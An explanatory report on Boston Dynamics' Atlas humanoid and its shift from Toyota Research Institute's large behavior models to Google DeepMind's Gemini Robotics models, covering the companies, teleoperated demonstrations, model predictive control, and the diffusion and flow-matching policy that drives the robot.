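# Boston Dynamics' move from Toyota Research Institute's behavior models to Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics

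## The companies, the Atlas robot and how robots learn from demonstrations

Boston Dynamics is an American company that builds robots for factories, warehouses and industrial sites. Hyundai Motor Group has controlled it since 2021. Its best-known machine is Atlas, a humanoid robot with two legs, two arms and a head. In October 2024, the company began joint research with Toyota Research Institute (TRI), the carmaker's research subsidiary, on software that learns to move Atlas from examples that people record. In January 2026, it announced a partnership with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to put DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models into Atlas. Crowe (2026), in *Boston Dynamics, Google reunite on next-gen Atlas humanoid*, listed TRI among Boston Dynamics' current collaborators that week and wrote that the new partnership's effect on the TRI work was unclear.

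### The four companies

Boston Dynamics began in 1992 as a spin-off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *SoftBank agrees to buy robotics firms Boston Dynamics and Schaft from Alphabet*. For much of its history it focused more on research than on business, and the U.S. military often helped to develop or pay for its robots, as Fortune (2017) noted. Today it sells Spot, a four-legged robot that inspects industrial sites, and Stretch, which moves boxes. Atlas is its third and newest product. Crowe reports that the company deployed more than 500 robots in 2025 and took in about $130 million.

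In working with Google DeepMind, Boston Dynamics has returned to a former owner. Google bought the company in December 2013, and Google's parent, Alphabet, agreed in June 2017 to sell it to SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor. Hyundai Motor Group, the South Korean carmaker, agreed to buy a majority stake in December 2020 and completed the purchase on June 21, 2021. Hyundai Motor Group (2021) put its own stake at 80 percent and SoftBank's at 20, and valued the whole company at $1.1 billion, which is consistent with the $880 million price that Crowe gives. In July 2026, Hyundai moved to take over SoftBank's remaining shares.

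Hyundai is also Atlas's first big customer and one of its suppliers. When it launched the product version of Atlas, Boston Dynamics (2026) said that Hyundai was preparing to put tens of thousands of Boston Dynamics robots into Hyundai factories, and that the parts maker Hyundai Mobis would supply the actuators, which drive Atlas's joints.

Toyota established TRI in 2016, with offices in California and Massachusetts. The institute works on energy and materials, driving, and robotics. Its reputation in robotics owes much to diffusion policy, a technique for teaching robots to handle objects, which Boston Dynamics' *New Joint Research Agreement Combines World-Leading Teams in Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) singled out as groundbreaking. The 2024 agreement paired Boston Dynamics, a Hyundai company, with a rival carmaker's laboratory.

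Google DeepMind develops Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models, which includes Gemini Robotics for robots. DeepMind works with several robot makers at once. Carolina Parada, its head of robotics, thanked Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots as partners in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026).

### The electric Atlas and the product version

Boston Dynamics has used the name Atlas for several different robots. The older ones were hydraulic, with pressurized fluid moving the limbs. The company retired the last of them in April 2024 and showed an all-electric successor the same week. *Electric New Era for Atlas* introduced it as a robot for real applications, with Hyundai as the first test site. According to the company's *Atlas Evolution from Research Robot to Industrial Humanoid* (2026), electric drive made the robot simpler, quieter and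 more efficient. In CBS News' *How Boston Dynamics upgraded the Atlas robot*, reporter Will Croxton recalled the Atlas of 2021 as bulky and stiff, though it could run and jump. Unlike a person, the electric robot can turn its arms, head and torso through 360 degrees. It can also get up off the floor using only its feet.

That 2024 machine was a prototype, and Boston Dynamics unveiled a redesigned version for sale in January 2026. The differences between them matter for both software and customers. In the table, the prototype's height and weight come from The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors*. Its joint counts come from Boston Dynamics' *Large Behavior Models Atlas Find New Footing*, the main technical account of the work with TRI. The product's figures come from Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2026), except for the number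 of fingers, which comes from Crowe. A degree of freedom is one independent way a joint can move.

| | Electric prototype | Product version, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1.75 m | 1.9 m |
| Weight | 90 kg | 90 kg |
| Degrees of freedom | 50 | 56 |
| Hands | Grippers with 7 degrees of freedom each | Four-fingered hands with touch sensors in fingers and palm |

The product's lifting capacity can't be strictly compared with that of the robot announced in April 2024, because Boston Dynamics gave no figure then. It promised only that the robot would be stronger than the hydraulic one, and it was still testing several grippers. The product can lift 50 kg for an instant, 30 kg sustained and 20 kg with one hand, according to the company. The sustained figure is a better guide to a working shift than the 50 kg that headlines repeat. Heavy lifting cuts the battery life from four hours to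 two, after which the robot swaps its own battery in about three minutes.

The software that TRI and Boston Dynamics trained on the prototype outputs positions for that robot's gripper joints, so it cannot run unchanged on the new hands, which have different fingers. Engineers call a particular robot body, with its own joints, sensors and hands, an embodiment. Anyone who supplies AI for Atlas has to transfer skills from one embodiment to the next.

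### Programming by hand, and where it stops working

For years, engineers wrote Atlas's movements themselves. Boston Dynamics' *Flipping the Script with Atlas* explains how they did this for parkour, the running, vaulting and flipping over obstacles that the hydraulic robot performed in videos. Engineers first designed each stunt on a computer using trajectory optimization, which searches for a motion that achieves the stunt within the limits of the robot's motors. They stored each finished motion in a library as a template. They also gave the robot a rough map of the course, marking which obstacles to expect and which stunt to do at each.

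During the run, a depth camera measured the surroundings 15 times a second, software picked out the flat faces of boxes and ramps, and the robot used the template that best fitted them. If someone had moved a box half a meter to the side, Atlas would find it and jump there, but it would stop if the box had moved much farther.

The details fell to model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly plans a short way ahead using a physical model of the robot. Write x for the robot's state (its posture and speed) and u for an action, such as how hard to push against the ground. The model is a function f that predicts the next state from the present one:

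xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ)

The controller searches for the series of actions that it predicts will best achieve the desired motion, starts to carry it out, measures where the robot actually is, and plans again. Because it keeps correcting, a template does not have to fit exactly. A template for jumping off a 40 cm platform also works for a 52 cm one. MPC can also blend one move into the next, such as a jump into a backflip, but it could not get Atlas from a fast forward jog into a backflip.

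Parkour suits this method well because the boxes are rigid and don't move, the engineers know the stunts beforehand, and the hard part is the robot's own momentum, which Newton's laws describe. A crude model was therefore enough. The company wrote in *Picking Up Momentum* that its controller for parkour and dance considered only the robot's center of mass and inertia.

Atlas was harder to control when it picked things up. To have it carry a 7.5 kg plank, the engineers had to extend the model to every joint and link in its body and add a model of the plank, so that the controller could allow for the plank's weight before it began to pull the robot over. They also gave up on preparing a motion for every combination of walking and handling, because there are too many. For a throw, they instead gave the controller two references to reconcile, a standard jump from the library and a path for the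 tool bag. This approach depends on an accurate model, because an inaccurate one usually makes Atlas fall. A simple model misses some effects, but adding detail may make it too slow to run in real time.

Unlike a plank, a rope or a tablecloth changes shape whenever it is touched, and it is very hard to write an f that covers all of those shapes and still runs fast enough. Boston Dynamics said that rope, cloth and a car tire would be extremely difficult to handle with traditional programming, because their geometry changes and the tasks involve long sequences of moves. By contrast, an engineer could model any single factory part, but there are many parts, they lie at odd angles, and each new case means more behaviors to write and test. Robert Playter, then chief executive, gave this variety as the reason for turning to AI when he spoke about the product version in January 2026.

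The change was gradual. In its 2024 part-handling demonstrations, Boston Dynamics already used a learned vision model to find the parts and a specialized grasping program to pick them up.

### Learning from demonstrations

In the newer approach, engineers train a policy on recorded examples instead of writing the robot's behavior by hand. A policy is a program that turns what the robot senses into its next movements.

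To teach Atlas to move a part from a cart to a bin, a person puts on a virtual-reality headset, sees through the cameras in the robot's head, and moves the robot's hands by moving their own. This is called teleoperation. A computer records the camera images, the movements the person commands, and the robot's proprioception, which is its measurements of its own joints and posture. After many runs, engineers train a neural network on these recordings until it outputs movements like the person's when given similar images and joint readings. Then they let the robot try the job alone.

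The robot will probably fail somewhere in the task. It might drop the part, for example, and carry on with an empty hand. To fix this, the operator records some runs in which a part falls and the robot picks it up, and the engineers add these to the data and train again, without writing a rule for dropped parts. The Atlas team had almost exactly this problem. Its first policies did not react when a part fell or a bin lid closed, and the team fixed this by adding examples of recovery, without changing the algorithm. The team describes its work as a loop of four steps: collecting demonstrations, cleaning and labeling them, training the policy, and testing it. The team then uses the test results to decide what to record next.

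The procedure is the same for stacking blocks and folding a T-shirt, since no one has to describe cloth in equations. "If you can demonstrate it, the robot can learn it," Boston Dynamics wrote. The claim is broad, but it depends on someone being able to demonstrate the task. With the team's first teleoperation system, Atlas could crouch and reach but not take a step, so operators could not demonstrate jobs that needed walking until the team put trackers on their feet. Parada, quoted by Crowe, made a similar claim for learning by teleoperation and added that robots are still limited in tasks that need sensors they lack. Real-world data is also expensive to collect, and much of the interest in larger models comes from the hope that they will need less of it per task.

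In the work with TRI, at least, much of Atlas's ability still came from Boston Dynamics' own hand-built model predictive control (MPC). The teleoperation system runs on top of MPC, and the trained policy sends its commands through the same interface as the human operator. The policy sets where the hands, feet and torso should go, and MPC moves them there without letting the robot fall or its limbs collide with each other.

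### Large behavior models, vision-language-action models and embodied reasoning

Toyota Research Institute (TRI) uses the term "large behavior model" (LBM) for a single policy that engineers train on demonstrations of many manipulation (object-handling) tasks. A text prompt specifies which task the robot should do. The hope is that skills carry over between tasks. TRI expects each new behavior to need fewer demonstrations as these models improve.

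LBMs grew out of diffusion policy, a method that turns random noise into a robot's movement step by step, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. The version for Atlas uses flow matching, which trains the policy to predict the direction from noise to a demonstrated movement. The policy predicts a short sequence of future actions at once, called an action chunk.

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. DeepMind starts from one called Gemini. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and text and outputs robot actions, and developers usually build it on a model already trained on images and text. DeepMind pairs its VLA with an embodied reasoning model (ER), which interprets the scene and plans the steps but does not move the robot. If someone asked the robot to tidy a room, the ER would work out what to pick up and in what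 order, pass each step to the VLA, and check whether the step had worked.

Like a VLA, an LBM takes in images and text and outputs actions, so the two approaches are more alike than their names suggest. The main difference is what the model has learned before it is used on the robot. A VLA may have learned what a watering can is from pictures and text, while an LBM learns its skills mainly from demonstrations on robots. Even this difference is not clear-cut, since the Atlas team working with TRI named VLAs among its next steps.

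Both approaches aim at whole-body control, the coordination of legs, torso, arms and hands. This is hard for a humanoid to do without because reaching into a low bin, for example, requires bending the knees and shifting its weight as well as moving an arm.

### Timeline, 2024 to December 2026

- April 2024: Boston Dynamics retires the hydraulic Atlas and shows the electric one.
- October 16, 2024: Boston Dynamics and TRI announce joint research on large behavior models for Atlas.
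- March 12, 2025: DeepMind launches its first Gemini Robotics models; the encyclopedia entry *Gemini Robotics* lists Boston Dynamics among the companies with early access.
- August 2025: Boston Dynamics and TRI release a video of an LBM running Atlas, which Toyota UK's *AI-powered robot developed by Boston Dynamics and Toyota Research Institute* (2025) dates to the week of August 22.
- January 5, 2026: Boston Dynamics (2026) announces the partnership with DeepMind, on the day it unveils the product version of Atlas.
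- July 2026: Hyundai Motor Group (2026) confirms on July 16 that its shareholders are pursuing SoftBank's remaining stake; on July 30 DeepMind releases Gemini Robotics 2, its first model to control an entire humanoid.
- October 7, 2026: Rohit Prasad, formerly of Amazon, takes over as chief executive of Boston Dynamics, as Pearl (2026), in *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout*, reported.
- November 10, 2026: DeepMind releases a newer VLA, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents as its most capable so far.

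## What the 2024 and 2026 agreements say

The contracts behind the two partnerships are not public, so the only sources available to outsiders are press releases and a few interviews. Boston Dynamics and TRI announced the first partnership jointly. Boston Dynamics announced the second at the CES technology show in Las Vegas (Boston Dynamics, 2026) and described it briefly in that day's product launch. The table compares what the partners announced each time.

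| | With TRI, October 2024 | With Google DeepMind, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Speed up the development of general-purpose humanoids | Put Gemini Robotics models into the new Atlas, so that humanoids can do many industrial tasks |
| Division of work | Boston Dynamics brings Atlas, TRI brings LBMs; the project draws equally on both | DeepMind brings foundation models, Boston Dynamics brings Atlas; both do research |
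| Leaders | Scott Kuindersma (Boston Dynamics) and Russ Tedrake (TRI) | None named; Alberto Rodriguez (Boston Dynamics) and Carolina Parada (DeepMind) spoke for the partners |
| Place | Boston | Both companies |
| First tasks | None named | Industrial tasks, starting with carmaking |
| Publication | No promise | No promise |
| Commercial purpose | "Useful robots," with no market or customer named | A transformation of manufacturing |
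| Safety | Research on human-robot interaction and on the case for calling new skills safe | A wish for models that are safe to deploy |

Some of the contrast comes from the occasions. In 2024, two research groups were announcing only a research project. In 2026, Boston Dynamics was launching a product at a press event that its majority owner, Hyundai, organized, so factories were bound to come up whatever the scientists had agreed to do.

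### Research on Atlas with Toyota

Under the 2024 agreement, a joint team from Boston Dynamics and TRI would record Atlas doing a wide range of tasks involving both hands and the whole body, train large behavior models (LBMs) on the recordings, and test them on the real robot and in simulation.

A pretrained model has already learned from a large body of data before anyone teaches it a specific task. Boston Dynamics wrote that the tests were meant to show that large pretrained models let a robot learn new whole-body skills quickly. Experiments would refute this claim, the project's central idea, if they showed that a pretrained model needs as many new demonstrations of a task as a model trained from scratch, even if Atlas performed well on video.

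The partners also planned to study "fundamental training questions for humanoid robots," which they did not list. An obvious one is how much of the training data must come from Atlas itself and how much can come from other robots, because an hour of teleoperation yields at most an hour of data. The partners also wanted to know how well a model can use sensing from the robot's whole body.

Pratt, TRI's chief executive, discussed the deal with Bloomberg alongside Tedrake and Aaron Saunders, then Boston Dynamics' chief technology officer. In Toyota Research Institute's summary of the interview, *Toyota Joins With Hyundai's Boston Dynamics on AI-Powered Robots*, Pratt described TRI's generative AI as a complement to what Boston Dynamics had already done. TRI and Boston Dynamics therefore divided the work much as Boston Dynamics and DeepMind did in 2026, with an outside laboratory supplying the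 model that learns skills and Boston Dynamics supplying the body and the means to control it.

The project's leaders, Kuindersma and Tedrake, each ran robotics research at their own organization. They based the project in Boston. TRI has an office in neighboring Cambridge, so the Toyota researchers could work close to the robot.

Neither partner promised to publish anything, though they mentioned TRI's record of releasing open-source models and datasets. In practice they were fairly open. On August 20, 2025, TRI and Boston Dynamics released a video of a large behavior model running Atlas (Toyota Research Institute, 2025), and Boston Dynamics' technical account covered early failures as well as successes.

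### Models for a product with DeepMind

The 2026 partners announced that they would integrate Gemini Robotics models into Atlas and also develop new models. Rodriguez, who directs robot behavior for Atlas, said that Boston Dynamics needed a partner to help it "establish new kinds of visual-language-action models" for complex robots. *Boston Dynamics’s next-gen humanoid robot will have Google DeepMind DNA* (Korosec, 2026) reports that Parada said on stage that DeepMind wanted to integrate its models with Atlas and to develop "the world's most advanced robot foundation model."

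If the partners mainly work on integration, Boston Dynamics' engineers will adapt DeepMind's model to Atlas's joints and hands. If they mainly develop something new, data from Atlas and the engineers' knowledge of it would shape the model itself. That would give Boston Dynamics more influence, but DeepMind might also learn more from the work. Parada called Atlas the first test case, according to Korosec. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Gemini Robotics models will power Boston Dynamics' Atlas* pointed out that DeepMind designs these models to work across many kinds of robot. Unless the contract forbids it, what DeepMind learns from Atlas could improve other companies' robots.

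Boston Dynamics wanted the models to add what it called "greater cognitive capabilities" in its product launch. Rodriguez was slightly more specific, saying that athletic performance would not be enough to make Atlas a product because humanoids also have to interact naturally with people. Boston Dynamics and TRI had also listed human-robot interaction in 2024, but as a research topic, while Rodriguez treated it as a requirement for a commercial robot.

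Parada told Crowe that DeepMind was exploring ways for Atlas to learn without seeing every object in advance, so that it would need less real-world data. The TRI project was based on a similar hope, although the two laboratories pretrain their models on different material. The partners' scientific aims are therefore more alike than the wording of their announcements.

The agreements differ most clearly in their first tasks. TRI and Boston Dynamics named none, while DeepMind and Boston Dynamics said they would start with industrial tasks in the automotive industry. Hyundai had already chosen some. Crowe reported that Boston Dynamics had recently completed a trial for Hyundai in parts sequencing, which means putting parts in the order the assembly line will need them. Hyundai wants Atlas to do this at scale in 2028 and to take on complex assembly in 2030. Neither DeepMind nor Boston Dynamics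 publicly made these targets a condition of the partnership.

Both partnerships combine research with commercial aims. Boston Dynamics had announced in 2024 that it intended to build a commercial humanoid, citing recent advances in AI. It already intended the electric Atlas for real applications, so the Toyota research was part of a commercial program from the start. The DeepMind partnership also includes research, which Boston Dynamics expected to begin "in the coming months," so the two companies had no joint results on the new Atlas to show when they announced the partnership in January 2026.

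The goal of building general-purpose robots also remained. Parada spoke on stage about meeting general-purpose human needs. Playter, in the product launch, called Atlas a first step toward useful robots in people's homes, though he told reporters that starting there would be a mistake because the robots cost too much, can do too little, and there are no suitable safety standards for them. The change since 2024 was that Boston Dynamics now had a first market and a waiting customer.

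The 2026 agreement also changed where the research takes place. The partners planned to work at both companies, and Boston Dynamics was to ship a fleet of the new Atlas robots to DeepMind, which would let DeepMind's researchers run their own experiments without traveling to Massachusetts.

### Safety

In 2024, Boston Dynamics and Toyota Research Institute planned research on "safety/assurance cases" for the robot's new skills. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers can build part of that argument for a hand-written program by inspecting its rules, but a learned policy has no such rules, so they need other evidence, such as large numbers of tests or a separate controller that overrides dangerous movements. The partners did not say which kind of evidence they would pursue.

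The 2026 announcement has less about safety. Rodriguez wanted models that companies could deploy "safely and efficiently," and Parada used nearly the same words, but neither described a method. The product version of Atlas can detect people and has what Boston Dynamics calls fenceless guarding, which protects people without a physical fence around the robot. These safety features are part of the machine, and the company listed them separately from its plans with DeepMind.

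DeepMind had described its own layered approach to safety the year before, in *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world* (Parada, 2025). The bottom layer consists of classic measures that avoid collisions, limit contact force and keep a moving robot from falling. Each kind of robot needs its own controllers for these, and DeepMind's embodied reasoning model can connect to them. In the layer above, the model evaluates whether an action is safe in its context. This layer is meant to catch mistakes such as putting a heavy part on an unstable stack, which a collision controller might allow because the arm would hit nothing on the way.

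DeepMind was also experimenting with "constitutions," sets of plain-language rules that steer a robot's behavior, and it released a dataset called ASIMOV for measuring how well models recognize unsafe actions. In principle, the layered approach would suit Atlas, because Boston Dynamics has decades of experience with balance and contact, and DeepMind could supply the judgment about context. But a model can recognize hazards well in a dataset and still fail to avoid them while moving a 90 kg robot, and the partners gave no plan in January 2026 for testing the combination.

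### What the companies left out

The partners did not disclose who pays, how long each agreement lasts, whether it is exclusive, or who owns the data and the trained models, so the announcements do not show who depends on whom.

Almost any payment arrangement is possible. TRI could have paid for access to Atlas, Boston Dynamics could have paid for TRI's software, or each could have covered its own costs. The 2024 partners said they would draw equally on each other's strengths, but they were describing expertise, which doesn't imply equal spending or ownership.

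The missing end date makes later silence hard to interpret. If the TRI agreement was for two years, for example, it would have expired in October 2026 without either company having to cancel it or tell anyone.

DeepMind has not reserved its models for Boston Dynamics. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reported more than 100 testers in addition to Google's robot-maker partners. Boston Dynamics was also working on AI with the Robotics and AI Institute, which Hyundai funds and Boston Dynamics founder Marc Raibert directs. It is not known whether Boston Dynamics may put another supplier's VLA into the Atlas robots it sells.

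The rights to data and models may matter most. If Boston Dynamics owns the demonstrations that operators recorded during the TRI project, it could use them to train other models, perhaps including a version of Gemini Robotics, and much of the value of the Toyota work would carry over to the new partnership. If TRI controls the recordings or the trained LBM, Boston Dynamics might have to record much of the data again. The product's new hands would require some new recordings in either case.

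Press releases are good evidence of when a partnership was announced, who spoke for each company and what aims both were willing to state in public. They can't show that the work went ahead as planned or that the models performed well. A release about one partner is also poor evidence about another. Boston Dynamics did not mention TRI when it announced the DeepMind partnership, but it had not mentioned the Robotics and AI Institute when it announced its partnership with TRI either.

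The praise in the two announcements is even weaker evidence, because companies nearly always praise the partner they are announcing. In 2024, Boston Dynamics and TRI presented themselves as two of the world's leaders in AI and robotics. Less than 15 months later, Rodriguez said that nobody in the world was better suited than DeepMind to build the models Atlas needed. Taken literally, that would mean TRI was no better suited, but Rodriguez did not compare the two laboratories' models.

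### Whether DeepMind replaced Toyota

No public evidence shows that Boston Dynamics chose DeepMind instead of TRI. For part of 2025, it worked with both. On March 12, 2025, Parada listed Boston Dynamics among the "trusted testers" of Gemini Robotics-ER, along with Agile Robots, Agility Robots and Enchanted Tools. Five months later, Boston Dynamics and TRI released their joint results on Atlas.

The tester role was limited. DeepMind's partner for building humanoids was then Apptronik, a competitor of Boston Dynamics. The model Parada said testers could use was the embodied reasoning model (ER), which does not itself move the robot. Boston Dynamics could therefore have used both laboratories' work on one machine. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a later version, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, as able to call VLAs or any other user-defined function. In principle, an engineer could make an LBM one of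 those functions, so that DeepMind's model would choose the next step and TRI's would carry it out. There is no public sign that Boston Dynamics tried this.

The January 2026 partnership overlaps much more with TRI's work. Rodriguez asked for VLAs, which do the same job as LBMs. Boston Dynamics could use each for different tasks, but maintaining two such systems for one product would be expensive. That is the best reason to suspect a replacement, but Crowe still counted TRI as a collaborator on the day of the announcement. He added only that "changes may be coming," and didn't attribute this to anyone at either company.

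The January announcement was about Atlas alone, but the DeepMind partnership has since extended to Spot. In April 2026, Google DeepMind gave its ER model the ability to read gauges and sight glasses (windows that show the level of a liquid), and said it had found this use through its work with Boston Dynamics. Spot is the robot that does this kind of inspection work. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* later presented a demonstration in which Spot fetches a snack on request, and Google published the code.

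In January 2026, the month of the DeepMind announcement, TRI spun out a company called Walden Robotics. Its chief executive was Tedrake, one of the two leaders of the Atlas project under the 2024 partnership. By March 24, The Robot Report's *Russ Tedrake to unveil stealth AI startup at Robotics Summit* (2026) was describing him as TRI's former senior vice president of large behavior models, the job he held when the project began.

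Walden also gives Toyota its own way to bring LBMs into factories. Walden's robots have worked at a Toyota plant in North America since February 2026, and Toyota helped lead the company's $300 million funding round. According to The Robot Report's *Walden Robotics launches at $1.1B valuation for general-purpose robots* (2026), Toyota's chief technology officer, Hiroki Nakajima, spoke of a "deep strategic partnership" with Walden. NextView, a venture firm that invested in Walden and so has an interest in its reputation, wrote that Walden was taking the LBM work out of TRI and cited the Atlas results as part of that work's record.

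Tedrake's new robots have two arms and a humanoid upper body but roll on wheels. Factory workers "aren't ready" for legs and "don't want them yet," he told Bloomberg, as quoted in The Next Web's *Walden Robotics launches with $300M, and its factory humanoids have no legs*. A wheeled robot can slow down and stop more easily near people, so it meets existing factory safety rules, and it has room for a bigger battery. The 2024 partnership aimed at whole-body skills, including the use of legs. Tedrake may well still think that research is worthwhile, but he has chosen a machine quite unlike Atlas for factory work today.

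Any commitments TRI made to Boston Dynamics in 2024 left it free by early 2026 to spin out Walden, a company that runs LBMs on its own robots. The Atlas project may have continued, since TRI is separate from Walden and could have kept some researchers on Atlas after Tedrake left.

One article does describe the partnership as over. In a July 2026 article about Walden, the business website i-SCOOP mentioned in passing that Toyota had "previously partnered on" Atlas before backing Walden. The article cites no statement from Toyota or Boston Dynamics on this, and the writer may have inferred it from the order of events.

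Neither Boston Dynamics nor TRI appears to have said publicly since January 2026 whether their joint work continues. Playter, Pratt, Kuindersma, Tedrake and Saunders spoke for the partnership when it began, but Tedrake now runs Walden, Saunders works for DeepMind, and Playter no longer heads Boston Dynamics.

Even if the Toyota work has ended, Boston Dynamics may not have ended it. Spin-outs usually take months to prepare, so TRI was probably planning Walden before the DeepMind announcement. Boston Dynamics may have looked for a new partner because it knew Tedrake was leaving, or TRI may have turned to its own robots because it knew Boston Dynamics would be working with DeepMind. The two decisions may also have been unrelated.

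## How Toyota's large behavior model controls Atlas

In an August 2025 technical post, Boston Dynamics and TRI explained how they built the large behavior model (LBM) that runs the electric Atlas prototype. The LBM sets targets for the hands, feet and torso, and Boston Dynamics' model predictive control (MPC) moves the joints to reach them.

### Recording a demonstration

The operator's headset shows a stereo view from Atlas's cameras, redrawn to match the operator's viewpoint. Software overlays the robot's state, current targets and sensor readings, and the hand controllers vibrate to give feedback. When the operator moves a hand 1 cm, Atlas's hand also moves 1 cm. Boston Dynamics found this one-to-one mapping intuitive, especially for two-handed jobs.

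The first version tracked only the operator's head, hands and chest. The team later added foot trackers, which let the robot also match the operator's stance, intention to step and support polygon. The support polygon is the area of floor that the feet enclose. A person or robot standing still has to keep its weight over this area.

Foot control helps even when Atlas stays in place. To take parts out of a tote on the floor, the operator has to set the robot's feet wide apart and bend its knees, or it will hit the tote.

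MPC handles balance, so the operator can concentrate on the task. Balancing Atlas by imitation alone would be very hard because a person's weight is distributed differently from the 90 kg robot's.

### From recordings to a trained policy

After recording, the team checks the data. Boston Dynamics wrote that it relied heavily on tools for reviewing and filtering recordings and for giving feedback on them, but did not say what the reviewers rejected. TRI's experience with its own robots suggests why the checking matters. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by TRI's LBM team, reports that some demonstrations began with the robot standing still because the operator made a mistake or the control screen loaded slowly. In simulation, policies trained on these recordings had trouble starting to move.

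Removing the still frames helped policies that TRI trained on a single simulated task, but it made the general model more likely to start a task nobody had asked for. The team therefore kept the still frames for the first, broad stage of training, then removed them when specializing the model for individual simulated tasks.

Each recording also needs a text label so the model can connect prompts with movements. For its own data, TRI used one instruction written by a person and five rewordings by ChatGPT. Many recordings from other laboratories had no label, and TRI gave those the instruction "do something useful."

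The Atlas team then trains one network on all the tasks together. Boston Dynamics cited growing evidence, some of it from TRI's statistical study, that general policies adapt and recover better than specialist ones. The approach is also practical because the company has only one network to deploy and improvements can carry over between tasks. After testing the policy, the team may record more data and change the network.

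### Inputs, outputs and the shared interface

The Atlas network is a diffusion transformer. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most language models, and a diffusion transformer uses one to turn noise into a useful output. The Atlas network has 450 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while language models often have billions.

It takes in images from the head cameras at 30 per second, proprioception and a text prompt. It uses a history of observations as well as the latest one, though Boston Dynamics does not say how long a history. Its outputs are:

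- joint positions for the left and right grippers
- the angle of the neck as it turns left or right
- a pose, meaning a position and an orientation, for the torso, each hand and each foot

The list does not include the knees, hips, elbows or shoulders, because MPC works those out. The network uses the same control interface as the operator, so it only has to reproduce the kind of commands a person gave. If it drove the motors itself, it would also have to learn balance from the recordings.

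Sharing the interface also saved engineering work. When the team added walking, it kept the network designs it had developed for standing tasks and extended the list of outputs. *HUMANO* (2026), a humanoid benchmark from other researchers, similarly uses one whole-body controller for recording, training and testing, although its policies output compressed codes for body motion instead of hand and foot poses.

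In the joint press release, Toyota Research Institute (2025) described the LBM as having "direct control of the entire robot" and treating hands and feet almost identically. This is a fair description of how the targets are set, since a single network sets them for the whole body and includes the feet as poses in its output. But it is misleading about the motors, because the network's output still passes through Boston Dynamics' controller before reaching the joints.

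The release contrasted Atlas with humanoids that separate walking and balance from control of the arms. In *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (2026), for example, one controller moves the robot's legs to follow commands for velocity, torso orientation and height, while a separate solver positions its arms. An operator can make such a robot walk forward or crouch, but can't choose where its feet land. Atlas's operator can control foot placement, and the policy can learn to do the same.

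### Diffusion policy and flow matching

People often do the same job in different ways. If half of the operators reach around a box to the left and half to the right, a network that learned the average of their movements would steer the hand into the box. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) addressed this problem by generating movements from random noise. In one test, a robot had to push a T-shaped block and could go around it on either side. The policy used both routes about equally often and stuck to one on each attempt, while some earlier methods favored one side or failed to commit to either.

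A diffusion policy removes the noise in K steps. TRI's own LBMs use this version of the rule:

Aᵏ⁻¹ = α (Aᵏ − γ ε_θ(O, Aᵏ, k))

Aᵏ is the partly noisy movement with k denoising steps left, and O stands for the observations. The network ε_θ estimates the noise, γ sets how much of that estimate to subtract, and α rescales the result. To train the network, engineers add known noise to a recorded movement and adjust the network to reduce the difference between its estimate and that noise.

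The Atlas team kept this general design but trained its network with flow matching. Boston Dynamics has not published its exact loss, the formula that training tries to make as small as possible. The textbook form, which Lipman, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Flow Matching Guide and Code*, describe as the simplest, is:

L(θ) = E ‖ v_θ(Xₜ, t) − (X₁ − X₀) ‖², where Xₜ = (1 − t) X₀ + t X₁

- X₁ is an example from the data. For Atlas, that would be a short sequence of demonstrated actions.
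- X₀ is random noise of the same size.
- t is a random number between 0 and 1, and Xₜ is the mixture of noise and example at that point: all noise at 0, all example at 1.
- v_θ is the network, and θ stands for its parameters. A robot's network also receives the observations and the prompt.
- X₁ − X₀ is the correct answer, the straight line from the noise to the example.
- ‖ ‖² is the squared size of the error, and E is the average over many random choices of t, noise and example.

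In a simplified example, a movement is a single number. If the demonstrated value is 10, the noise is 2 and t is 0.25, the mixture is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4, and the correct direction is 10 − 2 = 8. Following that direction from 4 for the remaining 0.75 of t gives 4 + 0.75 × 8 = 10, the demonstrated value.

After training, there is no demonstrated value to aim for, so the computer relies on the network for direction. It starts with fresh noise and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction the network gives, until t reaches 1. At first, that direction leads toward a blend of everything people did in that situation, including both ways around the box. As the numbers get closer to one of the routes, the direction turns toward that route. The hand moves only after these steps are finished, so the robot doesn't act on the early blend.

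*Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (Lipman, Chen and colleagues, 2022) showed that the paths diffusion models follow from noise to data are special cases of flow matching. Those paths curve and can overshoot. Flow matching also allows straight paths, which are easier for the network to learn. In the paper's image experiments, straight paths made both training and generation faster.

Speed matters more for a robot than for an image generator because the robot's surroundings change while the computer works. Chi and colleagues trained their policy with 100 noise-removal steps but used only 10 on the real robot, which cut the delay to a tenth of a second on a consumer graphics card. Boston Dynamics has not compared the two training methods on Atlas, so it is unknown how much the company gained from the switch.

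### Action chunks and their timing

Each time the Atlas model runs, it predicts an action chunk of 48 future actions, which covers 1.6 seconds at 30 actions per second. The robot usually carries out the first 24, which takes 0.8 seconds, before switching to a new prediction based on fresh images. At normal speed, the model therefore runs about five times every four seconds.

When a policy learns by imitation, a small error can put the robot in a situation slightly unlike the recordings. The next action is then a little worse, and the errors build up. Policies that predict one action at a time are more prone to this. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) introduced their action-chunking method in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* to address the problem, since chunks leave fewer separate decisions in which to go wrong. Chi and colleagues found that the robot also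 doesn't switch back and forth between two good routes within a chunk, and is less likely to get stuck imitating an operator's pauses.

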